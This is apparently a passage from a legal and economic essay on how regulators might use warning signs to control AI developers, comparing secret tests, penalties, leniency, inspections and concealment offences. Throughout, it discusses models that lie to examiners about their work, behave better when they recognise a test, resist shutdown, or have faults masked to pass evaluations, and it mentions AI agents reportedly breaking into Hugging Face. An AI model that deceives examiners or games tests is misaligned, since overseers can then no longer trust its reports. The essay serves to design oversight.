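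A statute would give developers better notice if it used Hanson's formula rather than Weil's. If it fixed Hanson's M and F, a developer could calculate the punitive damages for an accident of any given size before releasing its model. Under Weil's formula, a jury estimates the catastrophic risk after the accident, so the developer would know only that the award might be enormous. Notice would not remove the obstacle in *Philip Morris*, which concerns whose harm the jury may punish. The legislature could also help by raising its civil fines, since courts compare punitive damages with them. An award of $167 million looks far out of line next to California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

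A fine set by statute avoids most of these difficulties, because the ratios apply to punitive damages rather than fines, and anyone can read the amount in the statute. The separate constitutional limit on disproportionate fines, which let Bajakajian keep most of his cash, would still apply.

### Legal certainty in Europe

European courts ask whether people could have foreseen, with a lawyer's help if necessary, the legal consequences of what they did. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacists could sell, including vitamin C, complained that French law did not clearly define a medicine. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint because someone who runs a business should take special care to find out what the law allows. A large AI developer would therefore struggle to argue that it could not foresee a fine for a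 model that lied to its examiners, though it would have a better argument if the model had only got a date wrong.

European law also allows regulators more freedom over the size of a fine. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice let the European Commission apply a harsher method of calculating fines to a cartel that had operated before the method existed, because the companies should have foreseen that fines might rise within the legal maximum. The EU's AI Act also sets a maximum, so a developer can foresee the largest possible fine but not the likely one. If the Act ever allowed fines for signs, the Commission would probably have considerable freedom to set them below that maximum, though it could not make a harmless sign punishable after the event.

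### Who works out what the law requires

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the content of the law in advance, from standards, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards. A list of forbidden statements to examiners would be a rule, and a ban on "deceptive behaviour" would be a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who judge them later. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires.

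Suppose a rule that defines deception costs the regulator $12 million to write, and a standard that uses only the bare phrase costs $2 million to adopt. Under the standard, each new model costs its developer and the regulator a combined $500,000 in lawyers and experts. The rule is cheaper overall once the law has applied to more than 20 models. This favours a rule for common kinds of lie, which examiners will meet repeatedly, and a standard for strange new behaviour that may never recur or signs that change so quickly that a rule would be out of date before it had covered 20 models.

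Kaplow's comparison leaves out what developers do with a rule once they understand it. Tax lawyers have argued that vague laws are harder to exploit, because nobody can be sure that a clever scheme falls outside them. But a vague standard may also lead developers with no such scheme to cancel harmless products as a precaution. Bystranowski and Mungan count this kind of harm to innocent people against proxy crimes.

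### Announced and secret tests

A regulator that has published a clear rule must still decide whether to announce which parts of it examiners will test. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this decision to whether to tell drivers where police are posted. If drivers know, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, a few officers may slow traffic on the whole road, or may be so thinly spread that everyone risks speeding.

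Suppose a model has ten possible faults, each costing $1 million to fix, and the regulator has enough examiners to test for two. The developer pays a penalty P for each fault the examiners find and wants to minimise its expected cost.

If the regulator announces which two faults it will test for, the developer pays P for each one it leaves unfixed. It fixes both if P is more than $1 million, and it never fixes the other eight. If the regulator instead chooses the two at random and keeps the choice secret, each fault has a one in five chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs P/5 on average. Fixing a fault is worthwhile only if P/5 is more than $1 million, so the developer fixes all ten if P is more than $5 million and none if P is less.

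| Penalty per fault | Faults fixed if announced | Faults fixed if secret |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1m | 0 | 0 |
| Between $1m and $5m | 2 | 0 |
| Above $5m | 2 | 10 |

With a penalty of $3 million, a developer that does nothing expects to pay $6 million under a secret test. Fixing everything would cost $10 million, so it fixes nothing. If the test is announced, it fixes two faults. With a penalty of $8 million, doing nothing under a secret test would cost an expected $16 million, so the developer fixes all ten faults. Announcing the test therefore works better only when the penalty is too low for secrecy to get the faults fixed. Lazear similarly concludes that telling pupils exactly what a test will cover is best for those who find learning difficult.

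If the regulator cannot raise the penalty, it can hire more examiners. If they can secretly test for five of the ten faults, each fault has a 50 per cent chance of being tested, and the developer fixes all ten once the penalty exceeds $2 million. If two of the faults cause 80 per cent of the danger, the regulator can announce that it will test for those two. Fixing them costs $2 million, removes most of the danger and requires a much smaller penalty.

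Masking strengthens the case for secrecy. If a developer can train its model to pass an announced test for $200,000 per fault, then at any penalty above that amount it will mask the faults rather than fix them. It can't tailor the masking to a test it hasn't seen. But secrecy won't prevent general masking, such as a model's tendency to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

### Keeping the weights secret

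The developer in this example can fix every fault if it is willing to pay, but developers often have a limited number of engineers and must decide where they work. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this choice as a worker dividing effort between two tasks. The employer wants effort on both, but only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces how much it will pay for results on each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Letting the worker choose between payment schemes doesn't solve this, as long as pay rises in a straight line with results.

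The employer can instead write two schemes, each rewarding a different task more heavily, and commit to choosing between them at random. The worker finds out which scheme applies only after doing the work. A worker who dislikes risk will put effort into both tasks as insurance, but will also want higher pay for accepting the uncertainty.

Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme is better in any of three situations:

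- The worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier.
- The worker does not mind risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer gains too little from balanced effort.

Secrecy does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or is very averse to risk and the employer can measure results accurately.

For an AI developer, the two tasks might be reducing deception and reducing resistance to shutdown. The developer probably knows which is easier. The regulator wants both, since a perfectly honest model that nobody can switch off is still dangerous. The condition that developers are averse to risk is more doubtful. Investors who own shares in many companies may care little about the size of one company's fine. A small developer may strongly fear a fine that would bankrupt it, or may gamble because it could never pay the fine in full. Hiding how heavily each sign counts may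 therefore influence developers less than employees.

People proposed such secrecy long before AI. In 1830, Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would choose, so that they would study all of it. Ederer and colleagues also describe American law schools that cut full-time student numbers to raise their average test scores in the *U.S. News* rankings, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010, *U.S. News* signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its methods.

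### Publishing the behaviour and withholding the tasks

Students know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam questions, and few people consider this unfair. American workplace inspections work similarly. Employers can read the safety standards and the maximum fines, but under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, anyone who warns them of an inspection without authority can go to prison for up to six months.

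An AI regulator could publish:

- the definition of the forbidden behaviour, with examples of answers that count and answers that don't
- the method of scoring a model's answers
- the penalty for each level of result
- the date from which the rule applies

The regulator would withhold the test's date, its tasks, and the files and tools the model will find in it. This should still satisfy the legal requirement of notice, which covers what is forbidden and how heavy the penalty may be, but not how officials will detect violations.

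Withholding the scoring method as well would be riskier, because developers facing fines under a secret method would probably sue, as banking groups did over the Federal Reserve's stress tests. In these tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. It published the recession scenario but withheld many details of the models it used to calculate the losses, partly so that banks couldn't adjust their holdings to suit the models. The banking groups sued in December 2024 because the public had had no chance to comment on the models or the scenarios. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing both for comment.

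A fined developer also needs to see the task that its model failed, or it cannot contest the result. The regulator would have to retire each task it disclosed and write a replacement. This is expensive, but the regulator could publish the retired tasks as examples, so the rule would become clearer with each case.

Government evaluators already withhold some of their material. The UK AI Security Institute announced in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, but would publish selected results. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let the institute and its American counterpart test models before release. The tests used both public and private tasks.

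The EU's arrangements come closer to the compromise. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself. When it asks for access, it must state its purpose, its reasons and the fines for refusing, but the Article does not require it to reveal the tasks. None of these bodies can fine a developer for a bad result alone, so nobody knows how well they could keep their tests secret if a bad result cost a developer $100 million.

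### Keeping the tasks secret

The test itself is the most obvious source of leaks. If examiners send their questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions. To prevent this, the regulator would need to run the model on its own machines, or forbid the developer to keep the records and find some way to check that it hasn't kept them.

A secret test that leaks is worse than an announced one. In the example with ten faults, suppose the developer learns which two the examiners will test for, and fixes only those. The regulator sees a clean result, believes the threat of a random test has worked, and concludes that the model probably has none of the ten. If the regulator had announced the two faults, it would at least know that the result was no evidence about the other eight.

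Repeated testing makes a smaller penalty effective if the regulator chooses a fresh random pair of faults for each release, but not if it tests for the same two every time, because developers then know after the first test what all the later ones will cover. With random choice, examiners will test for any given fault once on average over five releases. A developer that never fixes the fault therefore expects to pay P for it, and fixing all ten at the beginning is worthwhile once P exceeds $1 million instead of $5 million. This assumes that a repair lasts from one model to the next, which may be optimistic if the developer retrains each model from scratch.

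Using more tasks would also make the result depend less on luck. A model that lies in 2 per cent of tasks has about a 36 per cent chance of not lying in any of 50 tasks, so two equally dishonest models could easily receive different verdicts. Over 1,000 tasks, the same model would lie about 20 times. A penalty based on the rate of lying over many tasks would be fairer than one triggered by a single lie, and would impose less of the risk that counts against secrecy in the economic model of Ederer and colleagues.

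Developers will often need to help write the tests, because they know their models best and may have seen behaviour that outsiders have not. But a developer that writes or pays for the tasks may also see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after OpenAI had announced its model's score in December 2024, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open. It held back some of the problems to check OpenAI's results independently.

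A regulator could accept suggested tasks from every developer and write its own variations on them. It could also test each developer only on tasks that came from others, although competitors would then have a reason to propose tasks that their own models pass. Under either arrangement, a developer that had helped write tasks could still guess what similar ones look like, so the regulator would also need some that no developer had influenced.

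## Which rules can use signs without punishing them alone?

A regulator can use a warning sign without penalising developers for the sign alone. It could let developers prove that the danger is absent, wait for harm and then examine their precautions, or be lenient with those who report the sign. It could also use the sign to choose whom to inspect, or punish only those who hide it. Most of these rules treat honest developers better than penalising the sign alone does, but none of them works against a developer who masks the sign undetected.

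Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show the differences. Each finds in its own tests that its new model lies about its work, like the model that claimed to have repaired a program. Alder tells the regulator, spends $5 million weakening the unintended aim behind the lies, and loses $10 million in sales because it releases the model late. Birch spends $1 million training its model to be truthful in the kind of test that examiners run, tells nobody, and releases it on time.

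Suppose a plain sign penalty charges $60 million for any recorded lie. Alder's report gives the regulator all the evidence it needs to fine Alder. Birch pays nothing unless somebody finds its internal records.

### A sign penalty with a defence

Bystranowski and Mungan would allow an affirmative defence to proxy crimes. After the prosecutor proves the forbidden conduct, the defendant could still be acquitted by showing that whatever would have made it harmful was missing. An official charged with accepting an illegal gift, for example, could show that he gave nothing in return.

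The law in England and Wales already treats knives this way. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, carrying most kinds of knife in public is an offence, but a defendant who proves a good reason, such as needing the knife for work, is not convicted.

The rule can make the defence easy or hard to prove. In the easiest version, the official only has to produce enough evidence to raise a reasonable doubt about the bribe. This is similar to making the prosecutor prove the bribe, except that the official loses when neither side has any evidence. Bystranowski and Mungan think this is useful when the official can get the evidence more easily than the prosecutor can. A stricter standard, such as proof that the defence is more likely true than not, makes it harder for guilty people to escape on weak evidence. They argue that even a defence that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt is usually better than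 none, because it frees a few innocent people who happen to have good records and hardly helps the guilty.

They make an exception where even innocent people are unlikely to have the evidence, and the lying model may well fall under it. Alder knows its model better than the regulator does, but it can't read the model's aims either. Alder could show that the model also claims success when it has nothing to gain, which would suggest a harmless habit but would not rule out a dangerous aim.

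In the earlier example of 100 developers, a plain penalty fell on 9.5 safe models and 4 dangerous ones. If the defence exempted half of the safe models and a tenth of the dangerous ones, the dangerous share of those penalised would rise from 30 to 43 per cent. If it instead exempted the developers with the best lawyers, the share would not change.

A legislature could let developers prove something easier, for instance that they kept the model from the public until an outside examiner approved the repair. Alder could prove this from its release records. The defence would then depend on whether the developer exposed anyone to the danger, which the developer controls, rather than on the model's aims.

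### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe published his proposal on 28 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system, but not what the system intended. Using the system internally would count as deployment. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

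Here a warning sign serves as evidence. If Birch's model wiped a hospital's records, the prosecutor could show that Birch had known about the lies and hidden them, and Birch would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable. If Alder's repaired model did the same damage, Alder could point to its report, repair and delayed release.

Slabe's template is section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. Under this section, which took effect in September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that nobody could reasonably have expected it to have any. "Large" means meeting at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18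 million.

The company has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, according to the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). A company that follows the guidance strictly can still fail to prove it, because the company may face unusual risks that the guidance does not cover. Slabe's offence would be easier to prosecute in one respect, because it would require proof only of the harm and of the company's connection to the system, whereas section 199 requires proof that a person committed fraud.

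He finds some support for this in two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). In both, the Court upheld convictions of senior company officers for violations that other employees had committed. Officers could be convicted without taking part in the violations or knowing about them, but could avoid conviction by showing that they had been powerless to prevent them.

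The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes instead to treat what a company's AI system does as the company's own conduct, as if the system were an employee. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. Courts would also have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) goes further than Slabe and would make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Krook examines cases in which an AI agent hires people to commit a crime, and finds that somebody is clearly liable under existing law in only one of 20 outcomes for the people and systems involved. Slabe accepts strict liability for compensating victims, and for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. He opposes it for serious crimes, because convicting a company that could prove it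 had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

The main weakness of Slabe's offence is that it applies only after the harm has happened. He also gives no figure for the threshold. If the threshold matched the $1 billion of property damage in the state AI laws, the offence would not cover the break-in that prompted it.

Critics worry that such defences reward paperwork, and an English case from 2018 gives them some support. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff, paid £10,000 in bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive investigated, and the company stopped a further payment of £29,000, dismissed the managing director and reported the matter to the police. Prosecutors charged Skansen with failing to prevent bribery, an older offence with a similar defence. Skansen argued that people in a single open-plan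 office did not need a detailed policy to know that bribery was wrong, but the jury convicted it.

Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, who work for the law firm that defended Skansen, report in *The Jury is Out on Compliance* that the prosecutor pointed to how few records the company had of its efforts to promote compliance. A developer that read about this case might reasonably decide to hire more people to write documents.

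The UK's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, tries to judge whether a company's compliance programme works in practice. Its *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme* tells prosecutors that a programme must be effective and "not simply a 'paper exercise'". A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* reports that in all the agency's corporate cases of failing to prevent bribery, the companies had some policies, but people sidestepped them or nobody enforced them. Policies alone evidently did not protect those companies, but nobody knows how many others avoided investigation because their policies looked good.

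The offence may still change behaviour without many trials. Mondaq's *The Compliance Conundrum* reports that the bribery offence has led to fewer prosecutions than many people expected, but to significant changes in how companies manage the risk. Slabe expects few convictions and thinks the point is to change industry practice.

### Reports in return for leniency

Under a reporting rule, a developer that finds a listed sign must tell the regulator within a few days, even if nobody has come to harm. The developer pays no fine if it reports the sign on time, keeps the evidence and holds the model back until it has repaired the fault. The regulator could fine a developer for staying silent only by proving that the developer knew about the sign. This duty would be broader than those in the state AI laws, which probably would not require a report about the lying model.

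American aviation has used a version of this since 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it hears about the violation some other way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A separate programme spares airlines from fines if they disclose a violation before the agency finds it and then correct it.

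Some of this would transfer badly to AI. Pilots can report anonymously because there are thousands of them, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so removing a company's name from a report about its newest model would hardly hide which company it was.

British prosecutors offer companies a less generous deal. Since April 2025, the Serious Fraud Office has normally invited companies that report themselves and cooperate fully to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, as Mondaq's *The SFO Publishes Its 2025-26 Annual Report* (2026) explains. Prosecutors then suspend the case while the company meets the agreement's terms, which often include a fine. Ultra Electronics, which had reported its own wrongdoing, paid £10 million plus £4.8 million in costs.

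A company will accept this only if it thinks silence is riskier, and the agency's poor record in contested cases makes silence look safer. Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) reports that the agency's prosecution of London Mining collapsed after almost a decade of investigation because the agency had missed nearly 600,000 items of evidence. The article asks whether the agency now relies on agreements because it struggles to win trials.

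Whistleblowers could make it riskier for developers to stay silent. The UK government has said it will go ahead with plans to pay them for information about corporate misconduct, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. An engineer who helped Birch train its model for the examiners' tests would know things that outside examiners could not easily discover.

Leniency can also spare developers who leave real dangers unfixed. If Alder reported the same fault in five models in a row and never dealt with its cause, each report would protect Alder from a fine. The regulator could limit the protection to the first report of a fault, and make clear that reporting a fault does not give the developer permission to release the model or protect the developer from victims' claims.

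Slabe objects, more basically, that better reporting gives the public more information about what happened but does not mark anything as wrong. Meanwhile, state officials have looked for other powers. Slabe reports that 15 states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and that Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August under the state's consumer protection laws.

### Signs that bring an inspector or a bigger insurance bill

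A regulator could instead treat the sign as a reason to look more closely. It would need to show only that the sign had appeared. Inspectors would then examine the model with more access than ordinary examiners have, and the regulator would act on what they found. (The EU's AI Act uses training computation in a similar way, as a presumption that the developer can challenge.)

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has supervised reactors like this since 2000. It tracks indicators such as unplanned shutdowns. If a reactor has more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, the commission moves it out of the best of four bands and inspects it more closely, but doesn't fine anyone for the shutdowns.

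Mistakes cost much less under this rule. In the example of 100 developers, 13.5 models show the sign. If each inspection costs $2 million, inspecting them all costs $27 million. Fining their developers $60 million each would cost them $810 million, of which developers of safe models would pay $570 million.

A regulator could also respond to the sign by requiring the developer to hold more insurance. American banks already pay higher rates for deposit insurance when supervisors judge them riskier. The AI regulator could lower the requirement after a satisfactory inspection, so a developer with a harmless model would pay the higher premium only temporarily.

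How much an inspection reveals depends on the inspector. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered the plant a good performer. Congress's audit office later concluded that the commission's inspections and assessments had given it inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant's condition.

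AI inspectors have a harder job, because even a model's developer may not understand why it lied. If inspectors recognised 70 per cent of the dangerous models they examined, they would catch 2.8 of the 4 with the sign and approve the other 1.2. Customers might then trust those models more than if nobody had inspected them.

This rule also makes Alder worse off for reporting. Suppose Alder pays $2 million for the inspection and $3 million for extra insurance. Birch's model shows no sign, so Birch pays neither. To reduce Birch's advantage, the regulator could also inspect some models at random.

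### Penalties for hiding the sign

The regulator could ignore the lie and penalise only concealment, such as masking, deleting logs or filing a false report. It would have to prove that the model behaves better in recognisable tests than in comparable ordinary use, and that the developer either caused the difference or knew about it and did not disclose it.

American emissions law, which Volkswagen broke, takes this approach to cars. It prohibits "defeat devices", which make pollution controls less effective in conditions that drivers normally meet. There are exceptions, such as for devices that protect the engine from damage. Manufacturers must disclose and justify features that alter the pollution controls. In practice, the regulator can build a case from how the engine behaves, without proving what its designers intended.

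An earlier settlement evidently did not deter Volkswagen. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties after the Environmental Protection Agency accused them of using software that let their engines pass the official test but emit more on the motorway.

An AI regulator could require developers to declare any training on material that resembles the examiners' tests, and to explain why they did it. Birch would then have to admit what it did or make a false declaration. The regulator could use training records or an employee's evidence to prove that a declaration was false, which would be easier than proving why Birch chose its training data.

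Models can learn to recognise tests without any help from their developers. If the regulator penalised every difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, it would be penalising another sign. It can avoid this by penalising developers only when they made a false declaration or can be shown to have known about the difference. But developers would then have a reason not to look for the difference, so the regulator would have to require them to look.

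### What the two developers would pay

The table uses invented fines of $60 million for failing to report, $300 million for failing to prevent serious harm and $500 million for concealment. It also assumes that Alder's repaired model does no serious harm. The last column accounts for the $15 million Alder spends and the $1 million Birch spends before any fine.

| Rule | Alder pays | Birch pays if nobody discovers the masking | Birch pays if somebody does | Chance of discovery above which honesty is cheaper |
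|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign penalty | $60m | $0 | $60m | Masking is always cheaper |
| Sign penalty with a defence | $0 if its defence succeeds, otherwise $60m | $0 | $60m | 23% if Alder's defence is certain to succeed |
| Failing to prevent harm | $0 | $0 | $0, or $300m after serious harm | 4.7% chance of serious harm followed by a conviction |
| Reporting with leniency | $0 | $0 | $60m | 23% |
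| Inspection and insurance | $5m | $0 | $5m | Masking is always cheaper |
| Penalty for concealment | $0 | $0 | $500m | 2.8% |

Birch pays nothing in the third column because no rule applies unless somebody notices something. The rules differ mainly in how they treat Alder. A plain sign penalty charges Alder $60 million for being honest, so Birch would not regret masking even if it were certain to be discovered. Leniency removes that charge, but Birch still saves $14 million by masking. A fine of $60 million outweighs this saving only if the chance of discovery is above 23 per cent.

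The penalty for concealment works at a much lower chance of discovery because it is larger and never falls on Alder. If random inspections discovered one in 20 cases of masking, the concealment penalty would make honesty cheaper, but the fine for failing to report would not. Inspections are therefore more useful for enforcing the other rules than for persuading developers to report. For a company with only $80 million to lose, honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 17.5 per cent, however large the official fine.

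The offence of failing to prevent harm also favours Alder. But a developer that considers a disaster very unlikely will give the $300 million fine little weight, and the fine comes too late to help the people who have been hurt.

### Drafting a sign that will last

Legislators still have to describe the sign in words, and developers will look for loopholes in the wording. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends using few proxies, stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly.

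Some laws prohibit almost exactly what they aim to prevent. The Sherman Act, the basis of American competition law, makes agreements "in restraint of trade" illegal. Of the five rules, Slabe's offence comes closest to this, because harm triggers it. The other four need a definition of the sign or of concealment, and a definition can cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars that could brake or steer to avoid a collision. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

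A purpose clause might state that the rule exists to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems in ordinary use. A court could then find that a developer had not met a duty to correct deception if its model was truthful only in tests. The article concedes that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. They are also riskier in a law that imposes heavy penalties, because a court that stretched the law's wording to fit its purpose could punish a developer without fair notice. They are better suited to a rule on inspections.

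Review requirements often work poorly too, because American agencies treat them as a formality. The statute could instead set a specific test. Inspectors would examine some models with the sign and some without it, and the regulator would replace the sign if danger was about as common in both groups. In the example of 100 developers, the sign appeared in 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If masking reduced the first figure to 10 per cent, the sign would no longer help the regulator distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

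The regulator would also have to move faster than agencies usually do. American officials raised the limit on supercomputer exports six times between 1991 and 2000, doubling it roughly once a year, and the controls still became useless. By METR's rough figures, the length of task that AI models can handle grew even faster, doubling slightly more often than every six months between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. At a similar rate, a limit based on ability could be badly out of date within a year.

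American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments on it, and wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. They can sometimes put a rule into effect immediately and take comments later, or issue non-binding guidance. These shortcuts are limited, and companies can challenge them in court.

A legislature could reduce the problem by putting only slow-changing definitions in the statute. "A false statement to an examiner about what the model has just done" does not depend on how capable models are, so it might last for years. The regulator could keep the tests, and any thresholds based on ability, in documents it can revise every few months. Frequent revision is much easier to defend if a new sign triggers an inspection rather than a fine, because a developer affected by the change would lose some time and $2 million instead of $60 million.
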